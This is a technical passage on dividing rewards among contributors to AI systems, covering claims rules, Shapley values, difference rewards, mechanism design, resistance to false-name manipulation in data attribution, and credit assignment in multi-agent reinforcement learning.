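The rule uses the highest-entropy pattern of overlap that matches the known totals. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread, so this pattern adds the fewest assumptions. Treating the claims as unrelated is enough only if some contributor worked on everything, because otherwise part of the reward goes unclaimed. With claims of 70, 40 and 30 on a reward of 90, 8.2% of the reward would go unclaimed.

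To correct this, let w_i be contributor i's claim as a fraction of E. The rule multiplies every claim by an overlap factor c, the positive number no greater than 1 that solves

c = 1 − Π_i (1 − c w_i).

Here c is 0.848. Unrelated claims of this reduced size cover 84.8% of the reward, and scaling the covered part up to the whole restores the original claims. (When the claims sum to exactly E, nothing overlaps and everyone gets its claim.) Contributor i's award is

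x_i = E w_i ∫₀¹ Π_{j≠i} (1 − c w_j + c w_j t) dt,

which gives the three agents about 49.4, 23.6 and 16.9.

Leave-one-out claims overlap in much the same way, since they count joint gains more than once. The awards are closer to the Shapley value (46.7, 26.7 and 16.7) than the Talmud rule's are. They can't always match the Shapley value exactly, partly because the model can't represent joint losses, such as the team's three-way loss of 10.

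Axioms can also conflict when data on overlaps is missing. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em describe a 2015 result by Gustavo Bergantiños and Juan Moreno-Ternero about museums that share the revenue from a joint pass. If the museums know which of them each visitor entered, they can split the revenue from each pass equally among those museums. This is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, the null-contributor axiom and additivity over groups of visitors. If they know only how many visitors each museum had, no rule satisfies all three.

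An example with two passes shows why. Suppose each pass costs 1, museum 1 had two visitors, and museums 2 and 3 had one each. If one person visited museums 1 and 2 and the other visited 1 and 3, splitting the price of each pass equally among the museums its holder visited gives totals of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If one person visited only museum 1 and the other visited all three, the totals are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The visitor counts are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those counts can't produce both results.

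The maximum-entropy rule satisfies symmetry and the null-contributor axiom but violates additivity. Paying data owners based on usage counts would also violate additivity, so an AI company's payments could depend on whether it divides revenue monthly or yearly. Recording which sources each answer used together would avoid this.

### Paying AI contributors at different times

Consistency matters most for payments, because a contributor may want its money before the others have settled. After paying C, the operator still needs the test runs that give the values of A with C and B with C, to keep the division consistent. Suppose the operator pays C its Shapley value of 16.7, then divides the remaining 73.3 using only what A and B earn alone. A gets 41.7 instead of 46.7, and B gets 31.7 instead of 26.7. A loses 5 because the second calculation leaves out how much more A gains from C than B does.

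Consistency also assumes that the total reward is final. If the operator pays C 15 under the Talmud rule and later tests raise the reward from 90 to 100, A and B divide 85 and get 57.5 and 27.5. Dividing 100 among all three would have given 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7, so C loses 1.7 by leaving early. A contract could promise C a later adjustment.

When a team's members change between tasks, the choice of axiom depends on whether the departing member's work stays. If a data owner accepts a final payment and leaves its records in the training set, consistency applies. If the owner can withdraw the records and have the model retrained, its departure changes the reward itself, and balanced contributions is the more relevant axiom.

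For training signals, consistency is mostly a computational convenience. The algorithm can calculate every agent's credit at once, and no agent leaves with its share before the others receive theirs. The axiom is useful if the developer calculates credit in stages, for example by fixing the tester's credit first and then dividing the rest between the planner and the coder. A consistent rule gives the same result either way, as long as the second stage uses the right reduced game.

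## Must the shares add up to the reward?

The leave-one-out contributions of the planner (A), the coder (B) and the tester (C) sum to 140. An operator that earned 90 would need another 50 to pay them out, but a training algorithm can use them as signals without paying anyone. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) accept balance as a requirement when people share costs, but argue that it has "little bearing" on agents whose objectives an engineer writes.

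### Difference rewards

Let G(a) be the team reward when the agents take the joint action a, let a_−i be the actions of everyone except agent i, and let c_i be a default action for i, such as doing nothing. Agent i's difference reward is

D_i(a) = G(a) − G(c_i, a_−i).

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed it in 1999 in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* under the name "wonderful life utility". Suppose agent i switches from a_i to a_i′ while the others act as before. The subtracted term contains c_i instead of i's own action, so it stays the same, and

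D_i(a_i′, a_−i) − D_i(a_i, a_−i) = G(a_i′, a_−i) − G(a_i, a_−i).

Whatever raises an agent's difference reward therefore raises the team reward by the same amount. Garrido-Merchán adds that the team has the same pure Nash equilibria as when every agent receives the full team reward. (In a pure equilibrium, each agent makes a definite choice instead of randomising.)

The full team reward has the same property, but it is noisier. If 100 agents each add an amount that varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the other 99 add noise with a standard deviation of almost 10 to each agent's signal. The difference reward removes all of this noise. Agents in real teams interact, so the improvement is usually smaller. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also considers subtracting the average reward over the agent's possible actions, which under some approximations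 gives the best signal-to-noise ratio.

The choice of default changes the size of A's difference reward but not A's incentive to improve the team reward. If A's default is to do nothing, B and C earn 20 without A, so A's difference reward is 70. If the default is a planner that passes the task straight to the coder, they earn 60 and A's difference reward is 30. In both cases, a better plan that raises the team reward from 90 to 96 adds 6 to A's difference reward.

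A developer can still lose the property by computing the second term carelessly. Suppose B writes its code after reading A's plan, and the developer deletes the plan from the record but keeps the code. The program still passes its tests, so A's difference reward is zero however good the plan was. Because B's code depends on the plan, the developer has to run B again without it.

### Can these signals balance?

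If the default is to do nothing, the difference rewards of A, B and C are their leave-one-out contributions, 70, 40 and 30. Charging each agent a fixed fee of 16.7 lowers the total from 140 to 90 without changing anyone's incentives. But the shares add up to the reward only while everyone works as usual. If C stops, the reward falls to 60 and the difference rewards become 50, 40 and 0. After the fees, the agents receive 40 in total, which leaves 20 of the reward undistributed.

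A fee can also depend on what the other agents do. To see how far this helps, leave out the team's three-way loss of 10, so that the full team earns 100. Give each agent the whole of every gain it has a part in, and charge it for the gain of the pair it doesn't belong to:

- A: 20 + 30 + 30 − 10 = 70
- B: 10 + 30 + 10 − 30 = 20
- C: 0 + 30 + 10 − 30 = 10

These shares sum to 100. If C stops working, A gets 50, B gets 40 and C owes 30, for a total of 60, which is what A and B earn. C loses 40 by stopping, as much as the team does.

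This doesn't work for the three-way loss. Each agent could prevent the loss by staying out, so each has to bear all 10. That makes 30 in total, and there is no fourth agent to receive the extra 20. In general, signals that give each agent the full effect of its own participation can balance for every subset only if no part of the reward depends on the whole team at once.

### Groves payments

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, used the same method for reports instead of actions. The head of a conglomerate allocates resources based on reports from the managers of its units, and a manager may gain by sending false information. Groves's scheme pays each manager their own unit's profit plus the profit that the head expects the other units to make, minus a constant. Each manager's expected income then rises and falls with the organisation's total expected profit, so accurate reports are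 in the manager's interest.

The best-known version is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values the first of two items at 6, another values the second item at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but doesn't want either item alone. Selling the items separately creates the most value, 11. Without the first bidder, the others could have had 9 instead of 5, so the first bidder pays 4. Similarly, the second pays 9 − 6 = 3. Each of the two keeps a difference reward of 2, which is the total value of 11 minus the 9 available without that bidder.

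The payments of 7 have to leave the group. Suppose the seller instead refunded them equally, 2.33 to each bidder. The third bidder could then claim that the pair was worth 10. It would still lose the auction, but the other two would pay 5 and 4, and its refund would rise to 3.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that if participants can have any preferences and money enters their utility additively, no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, make honesty optimal whatever the others report, and balance its budget. According to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), every mechanism with the first two properties is a Groves mechanism, and some Groves mechanisms also balance in special settings, such as deciding the order in which to process jobs.

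Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, consider mechanisms that must balance, even if they don't always choose the best outcome. They prove that if such a mechanism is deterministic, treats all the options alike and always makes honesty optimal, it must have a "sink", a participant whose report it ignores and who collects the others' payments. Ignoring the sink's preferences can lead to a worse outcome, but the worst-case loss per participant shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of participants, n, grows. Another solution is to require only that honesty be optimal on average. A mechanism can then balance and still choose the best outcome, if everyone knows the probabilities of the others' possible preferences.

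### When effort has a private cost

Groves also considers simple profit sharing, in which each employee receives a fixed fraction of the total. If employees care only about their pay, any positive fraction gives them the right incentive. The fractions can add up to one, so balance causes no difficulty unless employees bear costs that the team doesn't share.

Suppose two workers supply efforts e₁ and e₂ and split the output, e₁ + e₂, equally. Effort e costs a worker e²/2. Worker 1 maximises (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2 by choosing e₁ = 1/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to the output but only 1/2 to the worker's pay.

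| | Effort each | Output | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Best for the pair | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each worker ends up with 0.375 instead of 0.5. Larger teams do much worse. Ten workers who split their output equally supply 1/10 each, so together they produce no more than two workers do. Their surplus is 0.95, when it could have been 5.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no other way of dividing the output solves the problem. The theorem assumes that:

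- output rises with everyone's effort, with constant or diminishing returns
- each member has a private cost of effort
- nobody can observe individual efforts, so pay depends only on total output
- the payments always sum to the output.

Under these conditions, the efforts that maximise the surplus can't be an equilibrium for a team of two or more. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a short argument. At those efforts, each worker's last bit of effort adds as much to the output as it costs the worker. For the worker to supply it, their pay must rise by one unit for each extra unit of output. This has to hold for every worker, so in a team of n, total pay must rise by n units, but under balance it can rise by only one.

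This argument assumes smooth pay schedules, but Border's full proof also covers schedules that jump. If output falls by a small amount ε, nobody can tell who worked less, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter whoever did. Near the best efforts, each of the n contributors must lose about ε, or nε in total, but if pay must add up to output, total pay falls by only ε.

The team can reach the best efforts if it gives up balance. For example, each worker could receive 1 if output is at least 2, and nothing otherwise. A worker who supplies less than 1 would then lose the whole payment, so supplying 1 is optimal if the other worker does the same. The payments sum to the output when the workers meet the target, so the scheme withholds money only when they miss it.

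But somebody outside the team has to keep what the workers forfeit. Holmstrom sees this as a role for a firm's owner, and as a reason why firms with an outside owner may have an advantage over partnerships. The owner could abuse this role by bribing one worker with 1.1 to fall slightly short. If output is then 1.99, neither worker is paid, and the owner keeps 0.89 after the bribe. The bribed worker also gains, because 1.1 is more than the payment of 1 it forfeits. The scheme also has a second equilibrium, in which neither worker does anything, because one worker would have to supply 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn 1.

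Attitudes to risk can change the result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when output is low. The spared member can receive the fines, so the shares still add up to the reward. If the spared member is chosen at random, the threat deters risk-averse members from shirking, and the contract can sometimes achieve the best efforts.

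If the operator sees only the final result, Holmstrom's theorem applies to annotators who can save time by labelling carelessly and to firms that pay for their own agents' computing time. It matters less if the operator can measure individual contributions. In the two-worker example, each worker's difference reward equals its own effort, so paying difference rewards would produce the best efforts, and the payments would add up to the reward.

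The theorem doesn't apply to software agents with no costs of their own, because half the team reward ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the full reward. But a developer can recreate the problem by charging agents for tokens. If two agents each receive half the reward and bear the full cost of their own tokens, both will stop too early, as the workers did. Subtracting both agents' token costs from the team reward before dividing it avoids this.

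### Agents that choose their own tasks

A division rule can also affect whether agents settle on a stable plan. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) considers agents that each choose one or more tasks from a list of options. Task r earns W_r(S), where S is the set of agents that chose it, and the team reward is the sum over all tasks. A local rule divides each task's reward among the agents working on it, and tasks with the same welfare function W use the same rule. Each agent tries to maximize its own total share.

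Under an equal split, the members of such a team can keep switching tasks forever. Suppose a coder and a tester can each join either of two identical tasks. The coder earns 10 alone, the tester earns 0 alone, and together they earn 12. When they work together, each gets 6, so the coder moves to the other task to earn 10. The tester then follows to get 6 instead of 0, and the coder leaves again. The Shapley value gives the coder 11 and the tester 1 when they work together, so both prefer to stay.

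Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any collection of welfare functions, a local rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game built from them, whatever the tasks and options, if and only if the rule is a generalised weighted Shapley value of some functions W′. A weighted Shapley value splits each joint gain in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. The generalised version also ranks the agents in classes, and among the agents who produce a gain, only those in the highest class present share it.

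W′(S) is the total the rule hands out to S. If the shares must add up to the reward, W′ must equal W, so the designer can choose only the weights and classes. Earlier proofs relied on one especially difficult welfare function, but the 2014 theorem holds for whichever welfare functions the designer has.

The theorem also covers rules that don't balance, meaning that their shares don't always add up to the reward. For example, the leave-one-out rule gives the coder 12 and the tester 2, the same shares the Shapley value would give if the pair earned 14 instead of 12. The Shapley form therefore comes from requiring an equilibrium in every game, and balance only determines which amounts the rule divides.

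The guarantee has to hold for every possible set of options. If the options are limited, other rules may work, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mention one for agents that can each choose only one task to cover. It is an open problem which limits allow other rules. Another rule also works if rules don't have to be local. Dividing the whole team's reward equally among all agents balances and guarantees an equilibrium, but it gives agents a share of the reward from tasks they didn't join.

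### How good are the equilibria?

Suppose ten software reviewers can each check either a shared file worth 100 or a file of their own worth 9. The shared file needs only one reviewer. Under an equal split, even the tenth reviewer to join the shared file gets 10, so everyone chooses it and the team earns 100. Under difference rewards, a second reviewer on the shared file adds nothing and so gets nothing. One reviewer takes it, the other nine check their own files, and the team earns 181.

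Difference rewards always make the best joint choice an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the team reward from there by changing its own choice. Balanced rules can't guarantee this. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a welfare function with diminishing returns where, for every weighted Shapley value, there is a game whose best equilibrium yields only half the maximum welfare.

The comparison changes for the worst equilibrium. Suppose reviewer 1 can check file X or file Y, each worth 1, and reviewer 2 can check X or a worthless file. If reviewer 1 checks X and reviewer 2 checks the worthless file, neither gains by switching under difference rewards, so they can stay there and earn a total of 1 instead of 2. Under an equal split, reviewer 2 would move to X for a share of 1/2, and reviewer 1 would then move to Y.

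The price of anarchy is the smallest fraction of the maximum reward that an equilibrium can yield in any game. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) derive exact formulas for it in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*. When each task needs only one agent, the formulas give 1/2 for difference rewards and n/(2n − 1) for an equal split among up to n agents, or about 53% for ten agents. An equal split is the only balanced rule in their model, where a task's reward depends only on how many agents join.

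The best rule for these tasks guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and isn't balanced. In large teams, it gives about 0.42 to each of two agents on a task worth 1, whereas an equal split gives each 0.5 and difference rewards give each 0. So neither a balanced rule nor the difference reward is the best choice for a designer who cares most about the worst case.

*Distributed control and game design* (2019) finds that when agents add more value together than apart, the Shapley value gives the best guarantee, though a very poor one. If a task earns nothing until ten agents join, no agent gains by joining first, no matter how the rule divides the reward.

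### Which uses need balance?

The shares must add up to the reward when payments have to come out of it, as in a partnership. An operator with its own budget can add money or keep some back, and may accept a deficit or surplus in return for more effort or more honest reports. It should say in advance who covers a deficit and who keeps a surplus. Requiring the shares to add up also makes less sense when the reward is something contributors can copy, such as a trained model.

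Scaling the difference rewards down from a total of 140 to 90 is a risky compromise, because it can cut a contributor's share when that contributor helps the team. Scaling gives A 45, as the proportional claims rule did. Suppose A then changes its plans so that the full team earns 92, but no pair that includes A can use the new plans. A and B now earn only 10 without C, and A and C earn nothing without B. The difference rewards become 72, 92 and 82, and A's scaled share falls to 26.9.

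An explanation needs balance if it is meant to account for the whole reward. Shares that add up to 140 can't explain where a reward of 90 came from. But to find out how much the team would lose if an agent failed, we need the leave-one-out contributions, which need not sum to 90.

Balance is usually optional for training. Requiring it can do harm, because a rule that is balanced and gives null contributors nothing cannot also satisfy performance monotonicity. Garrido-Merchán notes that balance does matter when an algorithm uses the credits as learning targets, not just to reduce noise. For example, if an algorithm predicts the team's return by adding the values it learns for each agent, credits that sum to 140 will lead it to predict 140 for a team that earns 90.

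## Who can gain by splitting, copying or misreporting?

When a contributor has its own owner, that owner can change the data that the division rule uses. The owner of an AI agent can register it as two agents, a data seller can sell the same records under two names, and anyone who states a claim can overstate it. None of this raises the team reward, so any gain comes at the expense of the other contributors or the operator.

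### Splitting and merging claims

A claims rule is proof against splitting if no contributor can gain by dividing its claim among several identities. It is proof against merging if no group can gain by combining its claims into one. The planner (A), the coder (B) and the tester (C) claim 70, 40 and 30 from a reward of 90. Suppose A's owner registers two agents that claim 35 each or, alternatively, B and C submit a single claim of 70:

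| Rule | A, one claim | A, two claims | B and C, separate | B and C, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Equal awards | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Equal losses | 53.3 | 45 | 36.7 | 45 |
| Talmud | 52.5 | 45 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Random arrival | 48.3 | 45 | 41.7 | 45 |

Equal awards favors splitting a claim because it divides the reward per claimant, while equal losses favors merging claims because it divides the shortfall per claimant. The Talmud rule favors merging here because the reward is more than half the total claims. If the reward were 50, the rule would favor splitting, and A's owner would get 25 with two claims but 17.5 with one.

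Methods based on these rules have the same weaknesses. Serial sharing, which corresponds to equal awards, protects small suppliers when a large one supplies more, but not when the large one splits its labels across accounts. The annotator with 600 labels gets 15.93 from one account, but 17.85 in total from two accounts with 300 labels each. The split reduces the share of the annotator with 100 labels from 5.77 to 5.

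De Frutos (1999) proves in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that the proportional rule is the only rule immune to both manipulations. The theorem applies to rules that cover every claims problem, with any number of claimants, and give non-negative awards that sum to E. O'Neill's earlier version also assumed symmetry, a weak form of continuity, and that adding a claimant with a claim of zero changes nothing. De Frutos shows that these conditions are unnecessary.

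The argument is short for the three agents:

1. Merging B and C can't change their total, so A's award doesn't depend on how the other claims are arranged.
2. Break all the claims into 14 claims of 10. Equal claims must receive equal awards, which de Frutos derives from the two conditions, so each gets 90/14 = 6.43.
3. A owns seven of these claims and gets 45. Merging them again can't change that.

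If the claims have no common unit, we can squeeze each one between two claims that do, because larger claims must receive more.

Contributors can also move claims among themselves without adding or removing an identity. With a reward of 100, equal awards gives A and B 35 each and C 30. If A first transfers 10 of its claim to C, each contributor gets 33.3, so A and C together gain 1.7. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) studies rules that prevent such gains. An equal split prevents them because it doesn't depend on the claims. With three or more contributors, the proportional rule is the only one that prevents them while giving nothing for a claim of zero and never making an award negative.

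These theorems assume that the claims of the parts add up to the claim of the whole, but leave-one-out contributions don't. Suppose A's owner splits the planner into one agent that outlines the program and another that fills in the details. If removing either one cuts the team's earnings to 20, each has a claim of 70, and the proportional rule pays the owner 60 instead of 45. Using two identical planners would reduce the owner's pay, because each would be redundant and have a claim of zero.

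### Copies and parts under the Shapley value

Suppose two data sources are interchangeable and either is enough to train a model worth 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first owner registers a copy, each of the three sources has a value of 1/3, so the first owner gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3, although the model is no better. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses this example to argue that the Shapley axioms are inadequate for goods that sellers can copy freely.

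Splitting raises an owner's share in the opposite case, where the model needs both sources. Each owner again gets 1/2. If the first owner splits its data into two parts that are both essential, each of the three sources gets 1/3, so that owner again gets 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this case to prove that no mechanism can give every registered identity its Shapley value and also remove the gain from false names.

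In both examples, an owner with k identities gets k/(k + 1) of the reward. The second identity adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. A registration fee above 1/6 of the reward would therefore stop the manipulation, but it would also keep out honest sellers with small contributions.

### Rules that resist copying

Several alternatives remove the gain from copying, but each gives something up. For the two interchangeable sources, the shares after the first owner registers a copy are:

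| Rule | First owner, before | First owner, after | Second owner, after | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | resistance to copying |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | balance |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | balance |
| Shapley value of clusters | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | symmetry between identities |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | symmetry between stages |

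*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies games with diminishing returns. It calls a rule replication robust if an owner's copies never earn more in total than the original did. The Shapley value fails this test, while the Banzhaf index and the leave-one-out contribution pass.

The Banzhaf index satisfies 2-efficiency instead of balance. Under 2-efficiency, merging two contributors leaves their combined share unchanged, so a contributor never gains by splitting in two. But copying still halves the second owner's share. If the operator scales the shares up so that they sum to 1 again, the copier gets 2/3, as under the Shapley value.

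An owner can gain by splitting data among three identities even when the Banzhaf index is not scaled. Suppose the data are worth 1, and the model can be trained on any two thirds of them but no less. Undivided, the data have an index of 1. If they are split into three equal parts, each part adds 1 when exactly one other part is present and nothing otherwise. Each part's index is therefore 1/2, and the owner receives 1.5 in total instead of 1.

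Another approach keeps the Shapley value but changes the value assigned to each coalition. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports a test with two parties, one holding images of the digits 0 and 8 and the other images of 2 and 8. The second party registered up to four copies of its data. When coalition values were based on accuracy, its total share rose with each copy. Under the new values, its total share equaled the honest first party's. The Shapley axioms then hold for the new values rather than for accuracy.

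Burnat and Davidson group data into clusters before calculating shares. Their method links two items if they look like copies or close variants, treats everything connected by these links as one contributor, and prevents extra copies from adding weight in training. In tests on synthetic data, an attacker who registered copies or near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with clusters.

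The method can't detect an owner who divides data into parts that don't resemble each other. The operator would need other evidence of common ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks. The method may also put honest sellers with similar data in one cluster and make them share a single payment.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Asymmetric Data Shapley, which uses records of how a model was produced. It sorts contributions into stages, adds the earlier stages first, and averages the value each contribution adds over the possible orders within its stage. A copy of the original data falls in a later stage and adds nothing, so it gets nothing. The rule keeps balance and additivity, but it applies symmetry only within a stage, and a contributor counts as null if it adds nothing once all the earlier stages are in place.

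Zheng and colleagues tested Asymmetric Data Shapley in 100 simulated markets with three original datasets. Under the ordinary Shapley value, adding one set of exact copies cut the originals' total share to half, and adding a second set cut it to a third. Asymmetric Data Shapley left the originals' share unchanged. When the later data contained new information, the method paid the later contributors for the improvement their data made.

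In one test of Asymmetric Data Shapley, a service removed duplicate images and somebody then copied the cleaned data. The ordinary Shapley value gave the useless copy about 0.14 of a total value of 0.38 and the cleaning service almost nothing. Asymmetric Data Shapley credited the service for its improvement and gave the copy zero.

But a fixed order can also be unfair. If the planner, the coder and the tester each count as a separate stage, they get 20, 40 and 30, so the planner earns only its solo value even though the others depend on its plan. Contributors also have a reason to dispute the order. If two owners hold identical data and the records place one first, that owner gets everything. When the records are uncertain, Zheng and colleagues average over the possible orders. A copier who can raise the estimated probability that its copy came first to 20% then gets 20% of the value.

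### What should a false claim cost?

In a claims problem, a contributor can overstate their claim. In Zumer and colleagues' model, each unit of a true claim costs p_T to prove, and each unit beyond the truth costs p_F, which covers fabricated evidence and expected penalties and is at least p_T.

A contributor does best by reporting honestly if each unit of a true claim earns at least p_T and each unit of a false claim earns at most p_F. Under the proportional rule, one more unit of claim would earn A 0.32 and C 0.51. If p_T is 0.4 and p_F is 0.45, A does best by claiming 55.5 instead of its true 70, and C does best by claiming 38.3 instead of its true 30, provided the others are honest in each case.

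The operator usually has to set these costs before it knows the claims, so Zumer and colleagues look for costs that make honesty optimal in every problem. Under the proportional rule, a unit of claim can earn almost nothing in some problems and almost 1 in others. The rule therefore guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim is free and a false claim costs at least as much as it asks for. Equal awards has the same requirements. Equal losses can work with a slightly lower charge for false claims, but it also requires free proof when there are three or more claimants.

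The contested garment rule, or concede-and-divide, does better for two claimants. If they claim 70 and 40 from a reward of 90, the first gets (90 + 70 − 40)/2 = 60 and the second gets 30. Each extra unit claimed adds exactly 1/2 to the claimant's award, as long as neither claim exceeds the reward but their sum does. Honesty is therefore optimal whenever p_T ≤ 1/2 ≤ p_F.

No rule with reasonably smooth awards allows a wider range. Suppose one claimant claims the whole reward E and the other raises its claim from 0 to E. The second claimant's award starts at 0. When both claim E, their awards must add up to E, so the average gain per unit claimed, taken over both claimants, is 1/2. At least one unit must therefore add 1/2 or less to the award, and at least one must add 1/2 or more. Only the contested garment rule achieves the full range.

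For N claimants, the widest possible range is p_T ≤ 1/N and p_F ≥ 1 − 1/N. With twenty agents, for example, proof may cost at most 5% of a true claim, and false claims must cost at least 95%. TAL-1/N, a relative of the Talmud rule, achieves this range by first paying each claimant 1/N of its claim and then dividing the rest by equal losses.

These limits are strict because they have to cover every possible problem. If the operator already knew that the true claims were close to 70, 40 and 30, the proportional rule would keep everyone honest with p_T up to 0.32 and p_F of at least 0.51. For the same claims, TAL-1/N would need a false-claim cost of 0.67. Even when everyone is honest, proving claims that total 140 at a cost of 0.1 per unit uses up 14 of the 90 under either rule.

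Checking claims may also be impossible. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, considers shops that order more than they need when a supplier is short of stock. Suppose a supplier has 90 units and three shops need 30 each, but one orders 200. The proportional rule would give that shop 69, at the others' expense, while equal awards would still give each shop 30. Yamamoto turns this protection into an axiom that helps characterise a weighted form of equal awards. But the protection works only when the shops' needs match the weights. Under equal awards, a shop that needed only 20 could claim 30 and get all of it. The shop that ordered 200 could also get more by splitting its order among several names.

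### Letting agents rate one another

When the operator can't measure contributions, it can ask the contributors, but they have a reason to favour themselves. In *Impartial Division of a Dollar* (2008), Geoffroy de Clippel, Hervé Moulin and Nicolaus Tideman look for rules under which no one's report affects their own share. Each participant reports only how the others' contributions compare. If all the reports are consistent with one division, the rule must choose it.

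Suppose agents A, B and C agree that they deserve credit in the ratio 3:2:1. C reports that B deserves 2/3 as much as A, and B reports that C deserves 1/3 as much as A. A therefore gets 1/(1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 of the reward, or 45 out of 90. The same calculation gives B 30 and C 15.

If A now reports that B and C deserve the same, A still gets 45, but B gets 25.7 and C gets 18. These shares add up to 88.7, so nobody receives the remaining 1.3. No impartial rule for three participants can avoid this if it must also follow a consensus, because any two reports are consistent with some third report, which fixes every share at the value this formula gives.

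With four or more participants, an impartial rule can divide the whole reward. It picks one participant to receive the remainder, calculates the others' shares without using that participant's report, and averages the results over all possible choices. Suppose A, B, C and D share 100, and everyone agrees on the ratio 4:3:2:1 except A, which reports that B, C and D deserve equal shares. If the rule averages the available reports on each comparison, the shares are 40, 26.9, 20.7 and 12.4 instead of 40, 30, 20 and 10. A's report moves about 3 from B to C and D without changing A's own share.

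Impartiality removes the reason to lie for one's own benefit, but it gives agents no reason to report truthfully or carefully. Agents can also still gain by colluding. In the three-agent example, if B reports that C deserves as much as A, and C reports the same about B, A's share falls from 45 to 30, while B's rises to 36 and C's to 22.5.

AI agents that rate each other could use this mechanism if they have separate owners who don't coordinate. If one owner has two agents, each can praise the other, so false names are a problem here too. Because a rating never changes the rater's share, training agents on their own shares wouldn't teach them to inflate their ratings or to judge well. The operator would have to test the ratings separately, for example by rerunning some tasks without one of the agents, or use peer prediction, which scores reports against each other.

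### When the payer controls the model

The operator who pays the reward may have more control over its division than any contributor. In the three-agent team, replacing an absent planner with a default one cut A's Shapley value from 46.7 to 28.3. Under balance, the other agents receive the difference, so the operator can't keep it. But an operator that owns one of those agents can save money through its choice of default.

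*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar problem affects proposals to pay authors whose books an AI company uses for training. Under these proposals, a neutral third party would estimate how strongly each training text influenced the model's output and pay the authors accordingly. The company pays nothing for credit assigned to copyright-free text, so it gains when credit moves from authors to that text.

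The company can change attribution scores through ordinary further training. The attribution methods under study compare how the model would adjust to a training text and to the generated text. A text that the model has already learned well calls for only a small adjustment, which can lower its score. Training more on the authors' books can therefore reduce the authors' pay. The company can do this without altering the books, misleading the third party or knowing which attribution method the third party uses.

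Keating and colleagues experimented with a small language model trained on 20 copyright-free books. They treated 15 as books whose authors were owed payment and five as free, and repeated the test with five different selections. Authors originally received 72 cents of each dollar. Further training on only their books reduced this share by 9.1% under the attribution method TRAK and by 6.9% under the other method, LoGra. The strongest version, which also made the model unlearn some of the free text, reduced it by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra.

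This reduced the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of the authors' books from 68% to 48% in the strongest version, and to 61% in the mildest. But a second model that judged style matched the output to the right book 82% of the time in both versions, up from 67%. The experiments show that authors' pay can fall while the model keeps their style, but they don't show that the company loses nothing useful. It is also unclear how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

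One remedy is to fix the total payment to authors in advance and use attribution only to divide it among them. Moving credit to free text would then save the company nothing. The company could still shift money between authors, and might do so if it owned some of the books or wanted to punish a particular author. In the same experiments, the worst-affected author lost 88.6% under TRAK, far more than the average.

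## Do the axioms help teams of AI agents learn?

When one developer owns every agent, no owner could gain by splitting or misreporting, so the division of reward matters only through what the agents learn from it. The division can enter training in three places.

The simplest option is to use each agent's share as its reward. The algorithm trains the coder (B) on its share of 26.7 instead of the team's 90, and otherwise works as before.

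A critic, a network that predicts future return, can also learn the division, so nobody has to calculate it. Each agent's share is its own critic output, and training adjusts these outputs until together they match the team's return.

The third place is the advantage, the amount by which an action's result beats what the agent usually achieves. A policy-gradient algorithm changes agent i's parameters θ in the direction

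∇_θ log π_i(a_i | o_i) × A_i,

where π_i(a_i | o_i) is the probability that agent i takes action a_i after observing o_i, and A_i is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more probable.

### From counterfactual baselines to Shapley Q-values

COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, computes an advantage. Let Q(s, a) be the critic's prediction of the return when the agents take the joint action a in state s. COMA subtracts the average over everything agent i might have done instead:

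A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_{a_i′} π_i(a_i′ | o_i) Q(s, a_i′, a_−i).

If B writes good code half the time and bad code the other half, and the team's reward is 90 with good code and 60 with bad, the average reward is 75. Good code therefore gets an advantage of 15 and bad code gets −15.

COMA's advantage is a difference reward whose default is the agent's average action, so the subtraction doesn't change the agent's incentive to improve the team reward. If COMA beats an algorithm that gives every agent the whole of Q, it does so because of less noise, not a fairer division. Each agent's advantages average to zero, so the agents' advantages can't add up to the team reward.

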